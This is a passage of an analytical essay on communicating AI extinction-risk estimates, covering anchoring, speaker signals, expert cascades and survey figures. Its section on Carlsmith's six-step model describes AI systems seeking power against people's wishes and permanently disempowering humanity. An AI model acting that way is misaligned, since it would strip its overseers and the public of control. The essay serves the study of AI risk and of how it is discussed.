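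Anchoring and scale effects are hard to separate because a scale can contain its own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they were 90% sure the truth would fall above, or below. A second group gave the odds for those same values, and their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who answer in probabilities may start from 50–50 and adjust too little. Respondents using a percentage scale for extinction could be doing something similar, which would make their answers too high.

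The survey changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format (percent or odds) and examples (with or without). Based on the follow-up, the scale explanation seems to me at least as important as the anchoring one, but the two probably worked together, since the examples determined how low the bottom of the scale was.

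It's unclear whether either median reflects what the public believes. The 2% may be too high because people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, and the 1 in 30 million may be too low because the list led people to give tiny answers. When he gave the interview, Karger had not yet tried the second method on specialists or superforecasters, so he couldn't say whether their estimates would fall as sharply.

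### Two listeners who hear 10%

Suppose that a listener's new estimate is a mixture of his old one and the anchor, with the anchor counting for 0.4. That is slightly more than the index of 0.36 from the wheel experiment. After he hears 10%, his new estimate is

0.6 × old estimate + 0.4 × 10%.

Listeners who hear a figure of 10% move their estimates toward it. One who started at 2% moves up to 5.2%, and one who started at 50% moves down to 34%. The figure lowers estimates only for people who started above 10%, so it is false to claim that it generally misleads people downward from where they started.

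But their estimate can also be compared with the one they would have reached if the speaker had given her best guess. The table shows the results of the same formula for three figures she might state.

| Listener's old estimate | After hearing 10% | After hearing 20% | After hearing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 34% | 38% | 46% |

If the speaker believes 20% and says 10%, all three listeners end up four points lower than if she had said 20%. If she believes 40% and says 10%, they end up 12 points lower than if she had said 40%. In this sense a low figure does mislead listeners, whatever they thought before, because it leaves their estimates lower than her real figure would have. A newcomer can become more worried after reading the headline and still be less worried than if she had stated her actual view.

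If a speaker says the risk is "more than 10%", the statement taken literally gives a listener who already puts the risk at 50% no reason to change his mind. If he lowers his estimate to 34%, either the number has pulled him down or he has inferred that the speaker's own estimate is close to 10%.

The formula is only a rough guide. It treats 0.4 as the same for everyone, but the wheel experiment compared groups. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that researchers can't yet reliably measure how susceptible a given person is. The formula also assumes that people average percentages, which gives strange results for very small ones. A listener who started at 1 in 30 million would jump to 4%, over a million times his old estimate. If he thought in multiples instead, and moved four tenths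 of the way in powers of ten, he would reach only about 1 in 77,000. After the institute's survey, it is difficult to say which calculation is more realistic.

### What people believe before they hear a figure

Most of the public probably has no figure in mind. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites surveys from 2024 or earlier in which people described the risks to humanity in their own words. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Many more people must have heard of the danger since, but the results suggest that few then had a considered estimate for an anchor to shift.

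People can be concerned about AI risk without having an estimate of it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person could agree with that whether they put the risk at 1% or 60%. If most people, when asked for a percentage, would give something close to the institute's median of 2%, a 10% headline will raise more estimates than it lowers.

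Some audiences start with much higher estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard who had come to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky on superintelligence. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies carried on largely without outside interference. About 180 people attended the event in March 2026, and 89 of them answered both before and after it. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, which Kestin and Soares counted as 50%.

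Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band, counted as 70%. The median overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

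Familiarity with the subject made a large difference to who changed their estimate. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This resembles the finding that people who know more about a subject are harder to anchor, but people at the event heard an hour of argument, so the results can't show how a number alone would have affected them.

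The attendees were also unusual in having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about outside interference, gave a median of 5%. Some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors.

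The answer options may have raised the figures too. The lowest of the seven bands was "under 5%", so respondents couldn't distinguish 4% from one in a million. Each band also had a description. The one for 20–40% was "possible but unlikely", so someone who held that fairly mild opinion and chose by the description would have reported a risk of about 30%.

A headline figure of 10% would be a low anchor for an audience like this, but probably a high one for most other people.

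### Whether a range removes the anchor or adds another

A speaker who says "between 10% and 50%" gives her listeners two numbers, and either could act as an anchor. If they remember the middle of the range, 30%, the formula moves the listener at 2% to 13.2% and the listener at 50% to 42%. If they remember only the 10%, they end up at 5.2% and 34%, as they did with the low figure alone. If each responds only to the nearer end of the range, the first still moves to 5.2% and the second stays at 50%.

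An old experiment gives some reason to think that the number people hear first influences them more. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 among students who saw the sequence starting with 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it starting with 8. (The correct answer is 40,320.) The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The comparison with ranges is loose, because a range doesn't require any multiplication, but people nearly always state the lower end first. If the first number has a similar effect in a range, "between 10% and 50%" will have some of the same pull toward the low number as "at least 10%".

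The upper end of a range could restrain people in a different way. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies with 5,279 participants and found that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. They were less likely to adjust from an anchor by more than a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment the task allowed, even though the limit was plainly irrelevant to the answer. Moving from 10% to 40% covers a third of the distance to 100% but three quarters of the distance to 50%. A listener who treats 50%, the top of a speaker's range, as a limit may therefore find 40% rather extreme, which would be a mistake if the speaker meant that she could easily defend 40%.

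Anchoring can also make a researcher's own range too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave limits that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value fell outside those limits about 30% of the time. They attributed this partly to people starting from their best guess and not moving far enough in either direction. A researcher who starts at 20% and asks herself how much higher the risk could be may stop at 35%, even though she would have defended 50% if she had started with the most worrying evidence.

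So a range probably doesn't remove the anchor, but it includes a high number as well as a low one. If listeners give the high number any weight, their estimates should be higher than if they had heard only "more than 10%".

Researchers could test this directly by telling separate groups that an AI researcher puts the risk at "more than 10%", at "20%" or at "between 10% and 50%", and asking people for their own estimates before and after. Neither of the AI surveys described above did that. The Forecasting Research Institute varied how people gave their answers, and everyone at the Harvard event heard the same talk. The case for expecting a range to work better than a bound is therefore based on experiments on other subjects, namely rivers, arithmetic and the United Nations.

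## What a number signals about the person who gives it

Listeners who hear that Hubinger puts the risk above 10% form an opinion of Hubinger as well as of AI. They may conclude that Anthropic has calculated the risk, or that it wants attention before it sells shares to the public. A signal, in this sense, is what a statement leads listeners to conclude about the speaker's knowledge, motives or allegiance, and it affects how much weight they give the number.

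### Where listeners think the number came from

When a surgeon tells a patient that 2% of people die during an operation, the patient assumes that somebody has counted the deaths. Gold complains that the public makes the same assumption about AI risk, where there is nothing to count. In the debates over COVID, he points out, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He also doubts that the people giving the figures are experts in the sense most listeners imagine. Hubinger finished college in 2019, and Gold argues that narrow experience of alignment teaches nobody much about biology, government or how complex systems fail. (His point about youth doesn't apply to Hinton, who has given similar figures.)

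Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, is more concerned about trust. Cantrill, who builds computers, begins with a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a packed lab of humanities students that a virus was spreading through their machines. People panicked, pulled out cables and lost work in the week before finals, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed. Cantrill argues that the public has to trust specialists because it can't check most technical claims, so specialists should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He restates Hubinger's figure as a greater than 10% chance that a newborn will die before middle school, and demands evidence proportionate to that claim.

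The comparison is unfair to Hubinger in one respect, because the pranksters knew there was no virus. But Cantrill's argument about trust doesn't depend on bad faith, since a sincere specialist can also frighten people with a claim they can't check.

Shendruk argues that a famous expert's p(doom) rests on reputation, so the public has to trust the source instead of the method. That trust may be misplaced, since a paper she quotes, which reports a survey of thousands of AI researchers, acknowledged signs that these experts were not accurate forecasters across the survey's questions. She also doesn't think averaging helps, because averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

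Harford says people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, applied Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford adds that even an accurate number may be of little use. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether mainframes or laptops would meet it. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know what to guard against.

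The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had answered much of this before the 2024 US election, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A non-frequentist probability is one that doesn't come from counting, such as a credence. Alexander asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, from a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction, and from an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, although we know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much anyone knows.

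Ordinary words work the same way, he says. "No" is a good answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the "no" can ask.

Alexander also argues that judgement can produce useful numbers without a formula. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might tell a client that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander accepts that people hold opinions about AI more lightly than opinions about impeachment, but thinks a percentage is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers,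 has given a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Alexander compares citing that figure to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Listeners learn what an expert concluded and can read his papers for the reasons.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a percentage is dishonest unless somebody has counted something, but Gold's objection is narrower. He allows that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, and objects to announcing them in public. Alexander's advice to ask about the evidence doesn't help someone reading a headline. If 50% can express either perfect knowledge of a coin or complete ignorance, a reader can't tell from "more than 10%" alone how much Hubinger knows.

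Comparing AI researchers with Samotsvety and climatologists also flatters the researchers somewhat. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that were eventually resolved, and climatologists largely agree with one another. But the p(doom) figures in Shendruk's table run from ">0%" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ">95%" for Yudkowsky. According to a news report quoted by Currier (2024), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". Bengio's 20% and LeCun's view are equally good reasons to read what each has written.

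In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts of the podcast Increments reply to each of Alexander's arguments. They stress that forecasters should make their assumptions explicit, and they describe part of his discussion of 50% as insane. Alexander had written that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. A standard objection is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Destruction gets a half if the options are that AI destroys the world or doesn't, but a third if they are that it destroys, impoverishes or enriches the world. Alexander regards total ignorance as an imaginary case, because everybody knows that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But real forecasters also have to choose which past cases to compare AI with, and a percentage alone doesn't show which ones they chose.

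The dispute was still going in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reported in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarked that this made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. His figure for Rubio came from a betting market, where traders lose money if they are wrong. Alexander could accept the comparison, since he thinks both numbers express the chance of something happening. But a reader who sees them side by side may assume that both are equally well tested.

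Hubinger's "I personally think" did mark his figure as a judgement. He could also have added that nobody knows how to calculate the risk, which would have answered much of Gold's complaint. Gold would prefer that he warn people without giving a number, but this would only partly remove the impression of expertise, because "AI could kill all humans" also sounds authoritative when the head of alignment science writes it.

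### Blunder or marketing

According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who chairs a university communication department, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings can be sincere and still help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

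If the post was a blunder, Hubinger believed what he wrote and misjudged how outsiders would react. AI researchers should then have said similar things when there was no offering to promote, and the post might well contain remarks that a publicist would have removed. If it was planned marketing, there should be signs that Anthropic coordinated it, and the message should make the technology look powerful without making the company look unable to control it.

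Earlier statements favour the blunder explanation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, includes a 2011 remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Asked how likely extinction was within a year of roughly human-level AI, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. AI companies were also looking for investors in those years, so these examples are stronger evidence against a link with this particular offering than against a general suspicion of the industry.

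Hubinger also volunteered, in the part of the post Newport reproduces, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Seymour's theory explains why a company would want its technology to sound powerful, but not why it would advertise that it didn't know how to make it safe. A company could also gain from a reputation for power and still lose badly if politicians stopped it from building anything more powerful. Within about two days, Lichtenberg reports, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

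Anthropic's response is harder to interpret. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) describes the company's official statement to CBS as boilerplate about "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That sounds more like a company containing a problem than one enjoying a successful campaign. But on 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He might have said this because he believed it, to limit the damage, or to benefit from the publicity.

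Somebody planned the publicity for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this as evidence of a press embargo, which he considers normal for anyone leaving with a message. Nathan Lambert (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026) thinks Coxon was "totally unaware" of what was coming. Both could be right, since Coxon could have arranged a newspaper story without expecting 100 million views.

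Coxon had little obvious financial reason to promote Anthropic. He resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This evidence doesn't extend to Hubinger, who stayed at the company.

Some people suspect that researchers who say they fear extinction but keep building AI don't mean it. Goedecke explains that many researchers expect the first lab with a true superintelligence to be able to stop all the others. A researcher who believes this and thinks her own lab is the most careful has a reason to work faster. She may be sincere about her fear even if she is wrong about all of it.

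The evidence points much more towards sincere belief than a planned campaign. It doesn't refute Serazio, because his claim is mainly about the effect of the warnings. Hubinger may have helped to advertise AI, whatever he intended. But a listener would be wrong to conclude from this that Hubinger doesn't believe his own figure, because the effect of a statement doesn't show why he made it.

A better reason to discount the figure is that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go and work on it, and their colleagues then tend to share that expectation. Lab employees could therefore honestly overestimate what their technology will be able to do, for good or ill, even if no AI company ever sold shares.

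### Figures that sound respectable

A speaker can be sincere about the danger and still choose a number partly for how it will sound. Hinton described something like this in 2024. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He gave about 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

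Both figures circulate separately. If Anyone Builds It quotes the one above 50%, with no mention of the other. The December 2024 news report in Currier has the "10% to 20%" and presents it as Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction within three decades. Someone who had read only one of these pages would have a very different idea of how worried he was. (Part of the gap could come from the question, since Hinton's remark about 50% concerned "the existential threat" and gave no period.)

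The two figures illustrate the difference between a person's own view, based on their own reasoning, and their adjusted view, which also gives weight to others who disagree. Adjusting is often sensible. If a driver is fairly sure the next turning is right, but three passengers who also know the area think it isn't, he should become less sure, even if he can't see what is wrong with his reasoning.

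How far to adjust is harder to say. Suppose that Hinton's own view is 50%, the others he knows average 10%, and his adjusted view is 15%. He is then giving his own view a weight of one eighth:

(1/8 × 50) + (7/8 × 10) = 6.25 + 8.75 = 15%.

He would be treating himself as one of eight equally good judges. A Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology might reasonably give his own judgment more weight, though it wouldn't be absurd for him to consider the other seven his equals.

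His remark leaves it unclear whether he adjusted his belief. If he would bet as though the risk were 15%, then 15% is his credence, and the figure above 50% is only what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. If he would still bet as though it were above 50%, he was giving the public other people's opinion and letting it pass as his own. "I actually think" suggests the latter, but he also called 10% to 20% plausible and openly explained the difference.

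Coxon claims that AI executives hide their fears in public. In the words that paddo quotes, they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Coxon had joined Anthropic only that July, though he had worked at OpenAI before. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, but at least one executive has given a high number in public. Amodei's figure is 25%, well above Hubinger's bound. Altman's ">0%" is far more cautious, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about how worried he is.

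Executives may have a defensible reason for sounding sober. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that "some of the least sensible voices" became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't justify giving a lower number, because a person can say "25%" as soberly as "10%".

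Which figure sounds respectable also depends on the audience. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the probability of doom at 70% and said that people below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". A researcher who privately believed 5% might be tempted to give a higher number among people who agreed with Kokotajlo.

### Whether embarrassment makes listeners less concerned

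In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people who tone down their fears make listeners less likely to share them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns about superintelligence.) People are very good at picking up social cues, he says. Listeners will tend to treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious.

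He gives the example of a dinner with an elected official, at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might begin wiping everyone out in as little as three years.

Soares also cites the reception of the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He also reports that few celebrities answered his cold emails, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that a blunt message can impress people outside the field, but not that a milder book would have done worse, because nobody sent one to the same people.

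The history of SB 1047, a California bill, is even harder to interpret. The bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. If people really thought everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they propose annual paperwork? He concedes that they could each interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

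Commenters on the essay disputed several of these points. One agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought they also shouldn't act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. He argued that listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and feel less free to say why they disagree. He recommended stating the concern plainly while acknowledging which parts are contentious. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend a belief was obvious.

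Another commenter pointed out that the dinner is evidence about which worries officials are receptive to, not about how to express them, because the guests had raised a different danger. They hadn't tried raising extinction in an embarrassed way and failed. He also thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that he had found congressional staff receptive as early as 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some of the advances that changed how people in Washington talked about AI.

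During this exchange Soares applied his argument to probabilities. He described people who can't decide whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and answer an official so hesitantly that they convey only uncertainty. He thinks they should start with what they are quite sure of, which is that the companies are behaving recklessly. A commenter who takes the 25% view objected that he couldn't honestly tell an official that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how. He compared doing so to Iranians arguing confidently that the Shah's regime had to end. They were right in a sense, but they got a revolution that could have gone many ways.

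Soares's point about shame is plausible, and it applies to lower bounds. A researcher who believes 50% but says "more than 10%" because 50% sounds extreme is treating her belief as something to hide. But his evidence is anecdotal, and none of his anecdotes compares two ways of stating the same probability. An experiment could make this comparison fairly easily by having an actor give the same figure confidently to some listeners and apologetically to others.

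A critic of MIRI's communications argued that a spokesperson should report the range of credible opinion instead of her own estimate. He thought that someone who gives only her own number is a less trustworthy guide for the public, who want a broad view. He also argued that opponents can easily mock a figure close to certainty without discussing the danger. He thought it would be more effective to say that some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, so collectively nobody knows. He expected that this would alarm most people enough.

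A MIRI employee replied that saying "we're really not sure" would be dishonest, because the organisation's leaders are sure. The critic answered that it would be true if "we" meant humanity. He was right, but few listeners would interpret "we" that way when an organisation is describing its own position. The dispute is easier to settle if the speaker says whose opinion she is reporting. "Experts disagree enormously, and I'm at the worried end" is honest and also tells the public about the range of expert opinion.

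The employee also worried that an organisation committed to repeating the consensus might have to argue against its own beliefs. If every worried expert reported only the general range of opinion, nobody outside the field could find out how many experts were worried.

### When several speakers lean towards the same figure

Suppose three experts privately estimate the risk at 5%, 20% and 50%, which average 25%. A figure of 10% is already circulating, and none of them wants to give a public estimate too far from it, so each reports the midpoint between their own estimate and 10%.

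| Expert | Own view | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7.5% |
| B | 20% | 15% |
| C | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 25% | 17.5% |

A listener who treats the three reports as independent opinions will conclude that experts put the risk at 17.5% on average, when their own views average 25%. The listener will also overestimate how much the experts agree, because the reported figures span only 22.5 percentage points, while their own views span 45.

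If he has also heard the circulating 10% figure and counts it as a fourth opinion, his average falls to about 15.6%. That figure then has 62.5% of the weight in his average, 25% directly and 37.5% through the three reports. He might think the four sources largely confirm one another, even if the original 10% was only a journalist's shortening of "more than 10%".

A listener who knew how the experts had adjusted their numbers could recover their original estimates. Doubling a reported number and subtracting 10 percentage points gives the expert's own estimate, so expert C's 30% becomes 50% again. In practice, the listener would need to know both the figure the experts had moved towards and how far each had moved, and speakers rarely disclose either.

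A high anchor can instead make the experts seem more concerned than they are. If the circulating figure were 40%, the same experts would report 22.5%, 30% and 45%, which average 32.5%.

Whether the average recovers depends on whether the experts remember their original views. Suppose newspapers report the average of 17.5%, and it becomes the new circulating figure. If the experts again take midpoints from their original views, they will report 11.25%, 18.75% and 33.75%, which average 21.25%. After enough rounds, the average approaches the correct 25%. But if they have come to believe their own public reports, they will start from 7.5%, 15% and 30%. Their new reports will be 12.5%, 16.25% and 23.75%, and the average will stay at 17.5% however often they repeat the process. They will seem to be converging on the truth, but they will have lost some of the information they started with.

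Lichtenberg uses two effects to explain the reaction to Coxon. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because many others have endorsed it, rather than relying on their own judgement. Both can happen even when the original claim is true. Cantrill fears that such a cascade is happening with claims about extinction, as the number of frightened experts becomes "its own kind of evidence".

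paddo prefers another explanation, which he takes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people who already held a belief in private start to admit it once others do. If Hubinger and his colleagues had believed for years that AI might kill everyone, their replies to Coxon told the public something new about what people inside Anthropic thought. If they had mostly caught the fear from one another, as Cantrill suspects, their replies added much less to the evidence than their number suggests. Statements that researchers made independently, before they knew what their colleagues would say, would help to distinguish the two.

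Whether an expert's own view or her adjusted view is more useful depends on how many experts the listener will hear. A minister with a single adviser should want the adjusted view, because it already accounts for what the adviser's colleagues think. Someone conducting a survey should ask for experts' own views and combine them himself, because combining adjusted views would count the common opinion again with every reply. Hinton's adjusted figure of 10% to 20% could be useful to the minister, but his own figure of above 50% would be better in a list with Bengio's 20% and Kokotajlo's 70%.

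## What an honest range would represent

Different experts' estimates form a range. With Bengio at 20%, Hinton above 50% and Kokotajlo at 70%, a journalist could fairly write that leading figures put the risk "between 20% and 70%", even though all three might hold their opinions quite firmly. If a single researcher gave the same range as her own estimate, she would be saying that she was very unsure.

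"Between 10% and 50%" is ambiguous in the same way. The speaker may be unsure of her own estimate, leaning towards 20% but able to imagine arguments that would move her to either end of the range. She may be describing the spread of estimates among experts. Or she may have a model that calculates a probability from assumptions, and get 10% from optimistic assumptions and 50% from pessimistic ones.

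One person's uncertainty can be far wider than the disagreement within a group. In February 2026, leaders in the field attending the Summit on Existential Security gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence that January, the 10% date was 2027 and the 90% date was 2195. The forecasts concern different levels of AI, but that hardly explains why one range spans five years and the other 168. A reader who took the five-year range as a measure of how sure each leader was would be badly mistaken.

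### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build AI that plans, acts on its own and understands its strategic position | 65% |
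| People have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to take power permanently from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

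Multiplying the steps gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. With six factors, moderate changes to each one have a large effect on the product. If every step had a probability of 32%, the answer would be 0.1%, and if every step had a probability of 86%, it would be 40%. Carlsmith gave 0.1% and 40% as the low and high ends of his own range, and said that he held the numbers very lightly.

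In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising only the third step from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% gives 10.6%, though these are not his own revisions. He had replaced a point estimate with a lower bound, so readers learned that his figure had at least roughly doubled, but not what it now was.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suspected that the method had made the answer too low. People are often reluctant to give any one step a very high probability, and someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 26% out of six steps, however good the evidence. A chain of steps also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of them. For example, a laboratory might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step. Carlsmith replied that a claim that isn't broken into steps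 can hide how many things have to go wrong. He doubted that the missing routes made up more than half of the risk, but if they made up half, the total would be twice what his steps gave.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks specialists for forecasts, offers a newer range of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate of this happening by 2050 is 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

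"Between 1% and 5%" would be a poor summary of how unsure these experts are, because each figure belongs to a different future. Anyone who is confident that progress will be rapid should ignore the 1%. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and slow progress 75%, can combine the figures into one credence:

(0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × 1) = 2%.

### Who estimated what

The most widely reported figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Each received one of three questions about extinction. The median estimate was 5% among those asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% among those asked how likely humans'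 *inability to control* AI was to cause the same outcome.

Those answers are the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end in extinction, and it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, which makes the wording the likely cause of the difference. People can find a specific story more probable than the general claim that includes it.

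Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" instead. That wording excludes anyone who answered exactly 10%, which could be many people, because respondents tend to choose round figures.

Some researchers objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build machines better than humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja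 Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers considered the risk a real concern.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good response to the common suspicion that worried researchers were keener to answer, since respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The *FAQ* is less convincing on whether "5%" stands for a minute probability. AI Impacts argues that someone who believed 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. But the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment also started at 5%, and their figure fell almost to zero when the institute changed the question. AI researchers may well be better with small probabilities, but nobody seems to have tested them in the same way.

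The people at the February summit were much more worried. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of things like nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people from a circle that already took these dangers seriously. One critic guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

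In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the two groups because they disagreed strongly, according to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, so the gap is weak evidence about expert opinion in general.

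These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% less weight, although someone could misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about whether AI will kill people.

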